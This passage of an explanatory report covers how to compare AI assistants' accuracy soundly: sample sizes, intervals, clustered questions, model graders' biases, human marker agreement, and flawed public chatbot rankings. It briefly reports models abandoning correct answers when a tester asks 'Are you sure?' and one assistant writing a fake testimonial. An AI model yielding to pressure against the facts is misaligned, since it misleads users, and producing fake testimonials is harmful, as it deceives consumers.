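Here g is the gap in accuracy and d is the share of questions that exactly one of the two assistants gets right. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% and 0.84 sets the power at 80%. If A is five percentage points more accurate than B, and exactly one of them is right on 20% of questions, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.20 ÷ 0.05² = 628 questions. A slightly more exact version gives about 625.

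Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many questions. With the same 20%, a 10-point gap takes about 160 questions and a 2-point gap about 3,900. Product.ai's 220 shopping questions are enough to reliably detect a gap of about eight points, and AA-Omniscience's 3,000 questions are enough for a gap of just over two. In Miller's example, a three-point gap takes 969 questions, and Miller suggests that new tests contain at least 1,000.

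Two assistants being compared should answer the same questions. If assistant A is right on 80% of questions and B on 75%, a tester who gave each a different set would need about 1,100 questions per assistant to detect the difference. Using the same questions for both reduces that number because assistants tend to get the same ones wrong. This overlap also means that agreement between assistants is weaker evidence that an answer is correct.

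### Intervals, and a perfect score on 20 questions

A confidence interval shows how precise a score is. If many testers repeated the same test with new questions and each calculated a 95% interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The 95% interval is 63% to 90% for A's 24 right answers out of 30, and 46% to 78% for B's 19.

There can be a real gap between two assistants even when their intervals overlap, though readers often assume otherwise. Suppose A gets 80% of 1,000 questions right and B gets 75%. Their intervals run from about 77% to 82% and from 72% to 78%, so they overlap slightly. But if exactly one of them is right on 20% of the questions, the interval for the gap runs from 2.2 to 7.8 percentage points, which excludes zero. A tester who wants to compare assistants should publish the interval for the gap.

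The usual formula for a 95% interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of right answers and n is the number of questions. Miller recommends this approach, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works for thousands of questions. In their simulations of smaller tests, though, it made scores look more precise than they were. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. On a real test with 20 questions, some intervals extended past 100% and others had zero width. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older formula that was used to calculate the ranges above for A and B.

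The problem is most obvious when an assistant makes no errors, because the usual formula then gives an error rate of zero, plus or minus zero. But an assistant that is wrong 14% of the time has a 5% chance (0.86²⁰) of answering 20 questions without a mistake, so a perfect score on 20 questions is compatible with an error rate of almost 14%. To rule out an error rate above 1% with 95% confidence, a tester would need about 300 right answers in a row.

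### Questions that resemble one another

These calculations assume that every question adds new information. Ten questions about the same tax rule do not, because an assistant that has the rule wrong will probably miss all ten. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of questions in each group and ρ, which usually lies between 0 and 1, measures how similar the results are within a group. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the number of unrelated questions that would be equally informative.

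Qiu (2026) tested this in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* with a small mathematics model and grade-school problems made from templates. The score on 100 problems from 100 templates typically varied by 2.7 points from one draw of problems to the next. When the 100 problems came from only ten templates, it varied by 9.2 points, and the usual 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time. For these problems ρ was about 0.74, so 100 problems from ten templates gave only about as much information as 13 unrelated ones. For programming tasks grouped by software project, ρ was only about 0.03, so a tester has to measure ρ rather than assume a value.

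In the public broadcasters' news audit, 14% of Gemini's replies and 20% of ChatGPT's had a significant inaccuracy, leaving quotes aside. If the replies were independent, the interval for Gemini's six-point lead would be about 2 to 10 points. But the replies answered only 30 different questions, each asked by about 22 broadcasters. Even if the correlation between replies to the same question (ρ) were as low as 0.1, an invented figure, the interval would widen to about −1 to 13 points, so Gemini's lead could be due to chance.

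Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for groups of related questions. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, this made the margin of error three times as large. Miller also describes two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Dreadnought leads by about three points on two tests, one with 164 questions and the other with 250 problems translated into several languages. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on a third test, which has 5,000 questions. Only Galleon's lead is hard to explain by luck, even though Dreadnought wins more tests.

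### Ranking many assistants at once

Six assistants make 15 pairs. If all six were equally accurate and a tester accepted any gap with p below 0.05, the tester would declare 0.75 false winners on average. A simple correction is to divide the threshold by the number of pairs, which lowers it to 0.0033. Detecting a five-point gap then takes about 1,140 questions instead of 625.

The gap between first and last place is especially misleading. If six assistants each had a true accuracy of 75% and their errors were unrelated, the best and worst scores on 100 questions would differ by 11 points on average.

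Claiming a tie also takes evidence, because a small test can miss even a large gap. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026) used an equivalence test, which sets in advance the smallest gap that matters and checks whether the results rule out anything larger. Between December 2025 and February 2026, 47 volunteers put 62 open-ended questions to ten assistants through their websites and rated how closely each reply matched an expert's reference answer on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers converted the ratings so that 0% meant a perfect match and 100% the worst rating. Eight assistants, including ChatGPT, Grok and Perplexity, scored between 77.6% and 80.5%, and the test ruled out gaps of more than five points between any two of them. Claude with Sonnet 4.5 scored 47.0% and Gemini with 3 Flash 49.4%, also too close to separate.

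This is good evidence that the eight assistants were tied on this measure, but the measure is not truthfulness. All eight had average ratings below 2, which meant "mostly unfaithful", and that is implausibly low as a measure of the accuracy of ChatGPT running GPT-5.2. Aledhari and colleagues acknowledge that a correct reply could score badly because it differed from the one reference answer. The volunteers rated the replies with the names removed, but they had collected the replies themselves and may have recognized some.

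### What repeat runs add

The uncertainty in a score comes partly from which questions the tester chose and partly from variation in how the assistant answers the same question. Repeat runs reduce only the second part. A tester who can collect 600 replies could ask 600 questions once or 100 questions six times. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer varies evenly across questions from 0 to 100%, the 100 repeated questions would be only as informative as 225 questions asked once. New questions are therefore usually more useful than repeats for ranking assistants. A tester who does repeat questions should average the runs for each question first, because counting them as 600 separate questions would make the score look too precise.

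Repeats are more useful for telling persistent errors from occasional ones, as in Full Fact's ten weeks of daily questions. Lowering the temperature setting would reduce variation between runs, but Miller advises against it because it changes the behavior the test is supposed to measure.

### Getting easy questions right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) is a Google DeepMind test of how reliably models handle easy tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. Its 544 prompts come in 136 families of four, each with an original, or "seed", prompt and three variants that change details such as names or layout. To measure reliability, the researchers ran each of 18 models six times on every prompt, without web search or other tools.

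Their strictest score estimates the chance that a model gets all four prompts in a family right four times each, for a total of 16 right answers. If a model was right in c of its six runs on a prompt, the chance that four runs picked from the six were all right is

C(c, 4) ÷ C(6, 4),

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four runs from c. With six right answers out of six, this is 1. With five, it is 5/15, so one slip in 24 replies cuts the score for the whole family to a third.

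The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but their strict scores averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Small gaps between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single attempts and 29.4 points on the strict score.

If errors fell at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time. The top models did much better because they kept missing the same prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of single attempts right and scored 97.5% for getting the same prompt right four times, so asking it again would rarely have exposed a mistake. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in the strict score came from prompts that a model missed in all six runs.

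These results are a poor guide to factual hallucination because 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects. The tasks were not trivial for people either, as individual testers got 91% of the final seeds right.

### A test made from some companies' failures

Kelly and colleagues kept a seed only if at least one of five models had failed it in four attempts. Two of those models came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. For the variants, they added one more model each from Google and Anthropic. OpenAI's models placed first, second and fourth.

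The choice of panel could have contributed to that. Suppose each company's models have 100 weaknesses that its rivals' models lack, and each model on the panel reveals a random half of its own company's. OpenAI has one model on the panel, so the test includes 50 of its weaknesses. Google and Anthropic have two models each, so it includes 75 of each company's. If every company then fixes 80% of its weaknesses, OpenAI's next model fails 10 prompts and its rivals' next models fail 15 each, although all three are equally good.

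Kelly and colleagues point out that 16 of the 18 models came out after they had finished collecting prompts, but new models may inherit weaknesses from older ones. They also point out that models did about equally well on seeds and variants, but the panel for the variants was even more uneven than the one for the seeds. A better reason to expect a small effect is that models from different companies often failed the same prompt. In one prompt family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant.

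OpenAI's lead may well be real. The researchers could check by scoring all the models only on prompts that GPT-5.5, the OpenAI model on the panel, had failed. This would tilt the test against OpenAI, so if its models still led, the choice of panel could not explain their lead.

### How marking errors shrink a gap

A Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, marked all the replies in Humanity's First Exam. Claude Fable 5.2 reviewed a sample of the replies marked wrong and rated only about 3% as possibly acceptable. It did not review the replies marked right, so the number of errors Gemini missed is unknown.

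Both kinds of marking error affect a comparison. Suppose a grader catches 80% of wrong replies and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. If the true wrong-answer rate is e, the published rate is

0.8e + 0.1(1 − e) = 0.1 + 0.7e.

For two assistants that are wrong on 10% and 15% of questions, this gives:

| Share of all replies | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 10% | 15% | 5 points |
| Wrong, and flagged | 8% | 12% | |
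| Sound, but flagged | 9% | 8.5% | |
| Published rate | 17% | 20.5% | 3.5 points |

The 0.1 cancels out when the tester subtracts one rate from the other, which leaves a gap of 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 points. Both assistants look worse than they are, and the gap between them looks smaller. Detecting a gap of 3.5 points takes about twice as many questions as detecting a gap of 5 points.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend reversing the calculation. Here the tester would subtract 0.1 from each published rate and divide by 0.7, which recovers the true 10% and 15%. People must first mark a sample of the same replies to estimate the grader's error rates, and that sample adds its own uncertainty. In one example, with a grader that catches 70% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of sound replies, about 200 human-marked replies give an interval ten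 percentage points wide for a single model, no matter how many test questions there are.

### A grader that prefers one style

A grader that makes errors at the same rates for every assistant shrinks the gaps between them but leaves their order unchanged. A grader whose error rates depend on an assistant's style can create a gap between equally accurate assistants. Suppose assistants A and B are each wrong 10% of the time, and the grader catches 80% of each one's errors. It also wrongly flags 15% of A's correct replies, because A often hedges, but only 5% of B's, because B states everything flatly. The published error rates are then 21.5% for A and 12.5% for B, a gap of nine points.

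The order can even reverse. If A were wrong on 8% of questions and B on 12%, the published rates would be 20.2% and 14%. Asking more questions would measure the gap between the published rates more precisely but would not correct it.

Some evidence suggests that real graders do this. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), GPT-5 mini marked as wrong 8.5% of the answers that people had judged correct, typically ones that were right but hedged or incompletely phrased. Marking rules can also treat hedging differently on purpose. The human markers in *Halluscoring 2026* (2026) counted a wrong answer given with doubt as an error but not as a hallucination.

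Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how much a grader's quality depends on whose answers it marks. Fiedler's measure is the factor by which a grader shrinks a gap, which was 0.7 in the example above. When Gemma 4 31B marked mathematics answers, the factor was 0.67 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.64 for Gemma 3 12B, both small models. On biology answers, it was 0.53 for Qwen and only 0.18 for Gemma 3. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, applying a single correction to both models ranked the worse one higher with high confidence. These models are much weaker than current assistants, but the remedy should be the same. People need to mark a separate sample of replies from each assistant.

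### How accurate current graders are

In their study of models as judges, which sorted errors into five types, Liu and colleagues tested graders on replies that were supposed to stick to a source text. GPT-6 Sol caught 94.1% of the replies with errors but wrongly flagged 28.8% of those without. Perplexity Decider, a cheaper model that returns only a verdict and its probability, caught 68.5% and wrongly flagged 3.2%. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the measured rates.

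| Grader and task | Errors caught | Sound replies flagged | Published rate if the true rate is 10% | Published gap if the true gap is 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, short answers | 99.5% | 8.5% | 18% | 4.6 |
| GPT-6 Sol, source check | 94.1% | 28.8% | 35% | 3.3 |
| Perplexity Decider, source check | 68.5% | 3.2% | 10% | 3.3 |

As graders, GPT-6 Sol and Perplexity Decider shrink the measured gap between assistants equally, but they would report error rates of 35% and 10% for the same assistant. The true rate is 10%, which Perplexity Decider matches only because the errors it misses and the sound replies it flags nearly cancel out. At a true rate of 30%, it would report about 23%. A published hallucination rate therefore means little unless the tester names the grader and gives its error rates.

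GPT-5 mini's figures probably make it look better than it is, because the researchers discarded answers that it first marked wrong and then marked right on a second check. This removed some of its likely mistakes.

Graders do worse when they can't look anything up. In *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies*, Mao, Kaushik and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 without internet access to mark replies about false claims with made-up citations. One reply cited a nonexistent *Wall Street Journal* report that the Golden State Warriors play only in California. The grader passed it because the team's home games are in California. On a standard test of hallucination detection, the grader was right 75.2% of the time. If it erred equally often on wrong and sound replies, a true five-point gap between two assistants' hallucination rates would be measured as about 2.5 points.

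A grader's overall accuracy can also hide large differences between types of error. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), a study of AI systems doing industrial tasks, a model grader caught 92.2% of the hallucinations that people had marked, but about a fifth of its flags were false alarms. It agreed fairly well with people about factual errors but only slightly about logical errors.

### How far human markers agree

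All these accuracy figures treat human judgments as the truth, but people disagree too. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Correcting for chance agreement matters when errors are rare. Two people who each flagged a random 10% of replies would agree on 82% of all replies. If two markers each flag 10% of replies and agree on 90%, kappa is only (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

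Markers agree most when they have a verified answer to check against. In *Halluscoring 2026*, kappa between two human markers ranged from 0.94 to 0.98 across 17 models. Agreement is much lower on questions of interpretation. In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026), five people marked 30 replies, and their agreement was 0.56 on a similar scale. Agreement between the majority verdict of the model graders and that of the people was higher, at 0.72, although 30 replies is too small a sample to be conclusive.

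The choice of human marker can also change how accurate a model grader appears. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three model graders agreed with one person on 80% to 90% of claims and with another on 90% to 95%. The two people marked different claims, which may explain part of the difference. But GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that the first person had accepted, and the researchers concluded that the model was applying the rule against overstatement more strictly.

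Even markers who agree may have missed the same errors. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) found that people checking medical answers for the first time overlooked major and minor errors that later reviewers confirmed. A model's suggestions gave the reviewers more possible errors to consider, but they did not always agree about them.

In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), reviewers settled disagreements between human markers and model graders, and mostly sided with the models. The models may have caught errors that people missed, but their detailed reasons and highlighted passages could also have swayed the reviewers. A fairer procedure would give reviewers equally detailed reasons for both verdicts, without revealing which came from a person.

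If two people mark the same replies independently, a tester can estimate how many errors both of them missed. Suppose the first marker finds 40 errors, the second finds 30, and 24 errors are found by both. The first marker found 24 of the second's 30 errors, or 80%, so the first marker's 40 errors are probably about 80% of a total of 50. Together they found 46, which leaves about four that neither noticed. The real number is likely to be higher, because both markers find the obvious errors and tend to miss the subtle ones. The tester should make this estimate separately for each assistant, since errors may be harder to spot in one assistant's replies than in another's.

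## Why informal comparisons mislead

Most people who compare assistants try a few questions of their own, or go by a ranking in the news or a screenshot of an absurd reply. They never calculate a confidence interval or check a grader.

### What a personal test can settle

People who test assistants themselves have several advantages. They can ask the questions they need answered, and the replies come from the app, plan and settings they use. Developers have never seen the questions, so they can't have trained a model on them. Testers may also know the answers better than any outside grader. Monperrus (2026), a researcher at KTH in Stockholm, checked the answers of 29 models against his own biography. Several of them, including the GPT-5 family and Claude Sonnet 4.5, made no false statements about him. That doesn't show how much accurate information they could give about him, since a model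 that replied that it had no information would also have made no false statements.

A small test is good enough for many personal decisions. Suppose assistant A answers 85% of someone's questions correctly and assistant B answers 75%. If their errors are unrelated, A will score higher on a 20-question test about seven times in ten, and B about one time in six. Those are reasonable odds for choosing a subscription that can be cancelled next month. If the two assistants are equally good, choosing the one that happened to score higher does no harm.

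One bad reply can be reason enough to stop using an assistant for a particular task, such as checking medicine doses. But it doesn't show that another assistant is safer, because that one may later make the same mistake. A personal test also doesn't support a public claim that one assistant is more accurate than another, since other people ask different questions.

### Relum's ranking of ten chatbots

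In December 2025 Relum, which supplies games to online casinos, published a ranking of ten chatbots for use at work. The ranking gave each chatbot a "reliability risk score" from 0 to 99, where higher meant more problems, based on hallucination rate, customer ratings, consistency and downtime. Most of these figures come from News Ghana's *ChatGPT Scores Worst for Workplace Reliability Study*, and Grok's downtime comes from Teslarati's *Elon Musk’s Grok records lowest hallucination rate in AI reliability study*.

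| | Hallucination rate | Customer rating (out of 5) | Downtime | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35% | 4.7 | 0.81% | 99 |
| Claude | 17% | 4.4 | 0.77% | 75 |
| Meta AI | 15% | 3.4 | rare | 70 |
| Botpress | 15% | 4.5 | 0.37% | 41 |
| Perplexity | 13% | 4.6 | 0.18% | 31 |
| Gemini | 38% | 4.4 | 0.05% | 13 |
| Copilot | 27% | not reported | not reported | 11 |
| Grok | 8% | 4.5 | 0.07% | 6 |
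| DeepSeek | 14% | 4.7 | 0% | 4 |
| Kimi | 13% | 4.5 | almost none | 3 |

According to News Ghana, the hallucination rate made up half of the risk score, but the numbers don't fit that. Gemini had a higher hallucination rate than ChatGPT and a lower customer rating, yet its risk score was 86 points lower. Only downtime and consistency could explain the difference, and together they should have been worth at most about 50 points. Apart from Meta AI, the scores mostly follow downtime. Someone who chose a chatbot by its risk score would mainly have been avoiding outages, and could have ended up with Gemini, which had the highest hallucination rate.

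Readers cannot evaluate the hallucination rates themselves. News Ghana reports that Relum compared the chatbots' responses with "verified information sources" in several workplace scenarios. Neither News Ghana nor Teslarati says which versions Relum tested, how many questions it asked or who marked the replies. They also don't explain how Relum counted abstentions, or whether 35% is a share of replies or of separate claims.

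### How the figures spread and changed

Other sites repeated the ranking anyway. On 11 December the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC reposted an article about it, *ChatGPT named least reliable work chatbot in new AI reliability report* (2025), which said Relum had "stress-tested" the chatbots. Today Africa ran almost the same text. Both said that more than one in three of ChatGPT's answers contained false information, which is true only if the 35% rate is a share of answers. Teslarati, which covers Elon Musk's companies, presented the ranking as a success for Musk's chatbot, Grok, and recommended it for work where accuracy is critical. RobotDyn's *Grok Outpaces ChatGPT in AI Bot Reliability Race* called the hallucination rate a rate of "false positives", a term for false alarms.

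A reader who saw all of these articles might think that several publications had confirmed the result, but they all depend on Relum.

In May 2026 a similar ranking appeared under another company's name. *Most Reliable Chatbots for Everyday Jobs* (Ebenezar, 2026) attributes it to Legal Guardian Digital, which helps law firms appear higher in search results. The ranking's hallucination rates for Perplexity, DeepSeek and Copilot were identical to those in Relum's ranking five months earlier, as were Grok's customer rating and Kimi's consistency score. A new test would be unlikely to reproduce so many numbers, so the second ranking probably reused figures from the first, or both took them from another source.

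Other figures had changed a lot. Grok's hallucination rate rose from 8% to 15% and Kimi's from 13% to 27%, while ChatGPT's fell to 30%. PhoneArena's *Which popular AI chatbots hallucinate the most?* gives 32% for Gemini, down from 38%. Perplexity now ranked first, and Kimi, the safest choice in December, ranked fourth. Neither article explains whether the chatbots or the method had changed.

More careful publications also mix up categories. The BMJ's article reported that 29 of Grok's 50 replies in the *BMJ Open* health study were "highly problematic". Fox (2026), in *New study*, reports the same share, 58%, as "problematic", so the BMJ evidently used the total for all problematic replies as the figure for the more serious category.

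### A 600-prompt test that put Grok last

A test by the marketing agency NP Digital produced nearly the opposite order. *AI Hallucinations, Errors, and Accuracy*, by the agency's co-founder Patel, describes how the agency gave the same prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Perplexity, Grok and Copilot. The prompts covered marketing, general business, specific industries and consumer questions, and included control questions with known answers. People marked each reply as fully correct, partially correct or incorrect.

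| | Fully correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 59.7% | not reported |
| Claude | 55.1% | 6.2% |
| Gemini | 51.3% | not reported |
| Perplexity | not reported | 12.2% |
| Grok | 39.6% | 21.8% |

Each assistant probably answered about 600 prompts. "600 prompts across six platforms" could also mean 100 each, but a score of 59.7% isn't possible with 100 replies.

ChatGPT gave the most fully correct answers (59.7%), but Claude had the lowest error rate. The rankings differ because some replies were only partially correct, including about 39% of Claude's. *AI hallucinations are still real, BUT the studies are missing the point*, a newsletter by the head of FOMO.ai, which sells AI-written content, ignores this category and concludes from ChatGPT's score that the best AI available "gets it wrong four out of ten times". It also praises Claude for not answering when it lacks the information.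 Patel found that Claude's faulty replies usually left something out, which is different from abstaining because the reader gets no sign that anything is missing.

Grok came last in NP Digital's test but had the lowest hallucination rate in Relum's ranking. Chance is unlikely to explain NP Digital's result. With about 600 prompts, two equally good assistants would rarely differ by more than six points, and Grok trailed ChatGPT by 20.

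Different definitions of an error can't easily explain the reversal either. NP Digital counted omissions and answers to the wrong question as faults, and Relum may not have. But Grok did worst on both of NP Digital's measures, so it would still rank behind ChatGPT if the partially correct replies were moved into either category. Counting only invented facts might change the order, but Patel doesn't publish the number of fabrications for each assistant.

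The versions could matter a great deal, but neither company names them. Patel also gives no test dates and doesn't say whether web search was on. In a March 2025 test by the Columbia Journalism Review, Grok 3 was wrong on 94% of queries that asked it to identify news articles. In February 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, Grok 4 correctly answered 95.0% of questions about the news, just behind Gemini 3 Flash at 95.6%. The tests used different models and very different tasks, but a headline about "Grok" could have been based on either.

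The choice of questions is another possible cause. The assistants NP Digital tested struggled most with recent events, specialist subjects and requests with several parts, such as explaining a concept and giving an example. Relum's questions may have included fewer of these, but nobody can check without seeing them. Marking is equally hard to compare, because Patel doesn't report how often the graders agreed and the coverage of Relum's test doesn't identify any graders.

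NP Digital's test is the better evidence of the two because NP Digital at least disclosed its categories and marking scheme. But Patel's article gives inconsistent figures for the share of surveyed marketers who had seen hallucinated or incorrect content go public, with 36.5% in one place and over 43% in another.

Other rankings from 2025 don't settle the matter. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* gives NewsGuard's results for August of that year, when Claude repeated false claims in 10% of replies, Gemini in 16.67% and ChatGPT in 40%. Gemini was second best in this test but last for hallucination in Relum's ranking. NewsGuard tested ten false claims, each worded in three ways (Euronews, 2025), so Claude and Gemini differed by only two replies out of 30.

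Voronoi, a site for data graphics, published hallucination rates from Artificial Analysis dated 1 December 2025. The rates were 51% for GPT-5.1, 64% for Grok 4 and more than 87% for several Gemini models. They come from AA-Omniscience, where models have no web search and the hallucination rate is not a share of all answers, but Voronoi presents them as what users encounter in real-world use.

### Twenty-two questions in a newsletter

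In March 2026 Elon Musk promoted a new version of Grok by replying to a post from Artificial Analysis, which had just given it the lowest hallucination rate of any model tested. Kuzevska, co-founder of the marketing consultancy Revenue Experts AI, checked this in a five-hour test, asking Grok 4.20 Heavy, ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro the same 22 questions, once each and in the same order. ChatGPT and Claude scored 21, Grok 20 and Gemini 16.5.

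Unlike Relum's coverage or NP Digital, Kuzevska published every question and verdict, so readers can see what the scores measure. Only eight questions tested facts or were designed to induce hallucination, and ChatGPT, Claude and Grok each scored 7 on those. Grok's missing point overall was for writing a fake testimonial, which the other two refused to do, and not for a factual error.

Gemini scored 4 out of 8, missing four questions that the others got right. A paired test gives a p-value of 0.125, so the difference could be due to chance. Two of those four questions were about Kuzevska's company and its product, which few other users would ask about.

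One question was how many Chinese aircraft flew near Taiwan on 7 March 2026. All four assistants answered two, and Kuzevska marked them wrong. The answer key came from a CNN article, which reported a lull in flights from 27 February, interrupted by two aircraft on 6 March. The assistants may have shifted the date by a day, as Kuzevska believes, but daily military counts can run from one morning to the next, so a flight on 6 March could appear in a report dated 7 March. Taiwan's daily reports would have been a better key.

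Kuzevska also accused Claude of contradicting itself because it correctly reported a 13-day lull and then said the flights followed a "weeklong pause". But 27 February to 5 March is seven days, so the phrase fits the key's timeline.

### Eating rocks

People hear about the best-known failures without anyone having run a test. In 2024 Google's AI Overviews suggested eating rocks for health, and screenshots spread widely. Patel still uses that reply as an example, along with a claim that cats can teleport.

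A genuine screenshot proves that a system once produced a reply, which can be important, but it doesn't show how often that happens. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, imagines giving a chatbot the same simple sum a hundred times and usually, but not always, getting the right answer. If 99 replies are right and one is wrong, people are more likely to post the wrong one. The screenshot may also leave out an earlier message that prompted the mistake, or an instruction saved in the user's settings.

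Popular assistants generate more pictures of absurd replies even if they are no less reliable. If each of ChatGPT's billion weekly users asked one question a week and one reply in a million were absurd, ChatGPT would give 1,000 absurd replies every week. An equally reliable assistant with ten million users would give ten.

Some failures also disappear before others can check them. Several that Full Fact recorded had disappeared once its fact checks were online. A reader who can't reproduce a screenshot therefore hasn't shown that it was fake.

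### How luck and sharing work together

Suppose two assistants are each right 80% of the time and make unrelated errors. Their scores will differ by three or more points in about a third of 20-question tests. If they share many errors, so that exactly one of them is right on 20% of questions instead of 32%, a gap this large will still appear in about a fifth of tests.

Suppose 1,000 people each run such a test with their own questions, and the errors are unrelated. About 320 will see a gap of at least three questions, half of them in favor of each assistant. If only those people post their results, the average gap in the posts will be about four questions, or 20 percentage points, although the true gap is zero. Readers who saw all 320 posts could notice that some favored A and others favored B. But if A's fans share only the tests that A won, readers will see about 160 posts that may all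 be honest and all favor A.

A single tester can produce the same effect by repeating the test. Someone who runs three 20-question tests on these assistants has about a 69% chance of getting a gap of three or more at least once. A post that shows only that test will look like any other post. Companies and news sites select results in a similar way. Musk had a reason to share a benchmark that Grok led, and Teslarati had a reason to choose Grok's 8% for its headline.

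### Follow-ups, brand names and assistants as judges

Testers can also create a difference between assistants by treating them unequally. Suppose two assistants each get 80% of questions right, and the tester asks "Are you sure?" only when B gives a wrong answer. If B then corrects half of its mistakes, its score rises to 90%. Challenging correct answers can lower a score, because some models switch to wrong ones, as they did in the RIT team's film experiment. A fair test uses the same follow-ups for every assistant, whether the first answer was right or wrong, and reports the first answers separately.

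Knowing which brand wrote a reply can also affect how a grader marks it, which is why voting sites hide the names. The risk is greatest for replies that are neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. In NP Digital's test, a grader who liked Claude could have put it ahead of ChatGPT by upgrading only about one in eight of its partially correct replies. Patel doesn't mention whether the graders saw the names. Someone testing at home can ask a friend to paste the replies into a plain document in random order, although they may still recognize an assistant by its style.

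An assistant is better at judging another's answers when it has the facts. In Monperrus's test, the best model judges scored 0.93 out of 1 for finding known false statements, on a measure that penalizes both missed errors and false alarms. Without the facts, any of Kuzevska's four assistants would presumably have approved the others' answer about Taiwan. Kuzevska nevertheless recommends comparing several models and trusting an answer more when they all agree, a method that Revenue Experts AI sells.

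What assistants say about their own reliability is also poor evidence, because a chatbot has no record of how often it has been wrong. The same limit applies to their replies in Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics*, which invited them to comment on Forum AI's study of their news answers and on one another.

Kuzevska asked all four assistants how to verify Grok's claim and rated ChatGPT's answer the best. ChatGPT dismissed Relum's ranking, which had put ChatGPT last, as commercially motivated and impossible to replicate, and that criticism is fair. ChatGPT also cited hallucination rates of 0.7% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 4.8% for Grok 4 on Vectara's summary test. Kuzevska repeats both figures as evidence against the claim, although the Grok figure is for an older version than the one Musk was promoting. Kuzevska also writes that Grok's rate on the Artificial Analysis test had fallen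 to 4.2%, but the post quoted at the top of the same newsletter gives 22%.

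## What must be shown before calling one assistant more accurate

Nobody can check the claim that assistant A is more accurate than assistant B until the person making it states which versions, questions and errors it covers. A version that someone could test might read like this, with invented figures:

> From 1 to 5 February 2027, the free web apps of A (model X) and B (model Y) answered the same 1,000 questions, which the testers drew at random from a year of calls to an English housing helpline. Web search was on, memory was off and all other settings were at their defaults. A reply counted as wrong if it made any false statement about the law as it stood that day. A answered 80% correctly and B 75%, a lead of 5 percentage points (95% interval 2.2 to 7.8). A was wrong on 12% and B on 17%, and each abstained on 8%.

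Someone who pays for B can see that the result doesn't cover the paid version. The interval shows that the lead could be as small as two points, which may not be worth switching for. The past tense is important because either company could replace its model the following week. A headline writer without room for these details could still accurately write "A beat B on housing questions in February."

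### How far a result reaches

The most modest claim is that one assistant did better than another on a particular set of questions. It requires identical questions and conditions, sound marking, and enough repeat runs to show that another run would probably not reverse the order. The questions don't have to be representative of any wider set.

Claiming that A is more accurate on this type of question requires a random sample of such questions and a wider interval, because the gap between the assistants would differ in another sample. NIST published a statistical report on this issue, AI 800-3, in February 2026. NIST's summary, *New Report*, defines "benchmark accuracy" as performance on a fixed set of questions and "generalized accuracy" as performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population.

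Suppose assistants A and B answer 200 questions ten times each, and A leads by 3 percentage points. In each run, exactly one of them is right on 20% of the questions. Half of the variation in the gap comes from differences between questions, and half from random differences between replies to the same question. The 95% confidence interval for A's lead is 1.6 to 4.4 points on these 200 questions, but −1.6 to 7.6 points on all questions of this type. Because the second interval includes zero, the tester can conclude that A did better on this test but can't yet conclude that A is more accurate on the subject as a whole.

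NIST suggests estimating generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model, a method that is common in other fields but that few AI testers use. In a simple version, if p is the chance of a right answer,

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = the model's capability − the question's difficulty.

Software estimates both quantities from all the replies at once. NIST tried the method on 22 models and three benchmarks. In many cases it gave more precise results than plain averages, but it requires more assumptions. It can also flag questions that may be faulty, and it separates variation between questions from variation between runs. For example, the models averaged about 83% on both a set of logic problems and a set of problems about tables, but their answers to the same question varied more on the logic problems. A tester would therefore have learned more from repeat runs of the logic problems.

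The claim that A is more accurate in general use is the hardest to support. It requires a sample of everything people ask, in every language and on every plan, and only the companies have those conversations. Even they can't just compare error rates on their own traffic, because their users may ask different questions. If both assistants are wrong on 5% of everyday questions and 30% of tax questions, but tax makes up 5% of A's questions and 20% of B's, A will be wrong on 6.25% of its traffic and B on 10%, though they are equally accurate on each type of question. A fair test would put a pooled sample of both companies' questions to both assistants.

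The mix of questions also depends on what people believe about an assistant, since those who hear that it answers tax questions badly will stop asking them. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) make this point about legal research tools, where advertising and published tests affect what lawyers ask.

A tester who shows that A leads on every type of question doesn't need to know the mix, because no mix would put B ahead. This takes a very large study. If A really leads on ten types, a study with an 80% chance of detecting each lead has only about an 11% chance of detecting all ten.

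### Legal tools sold as free of hallucinations

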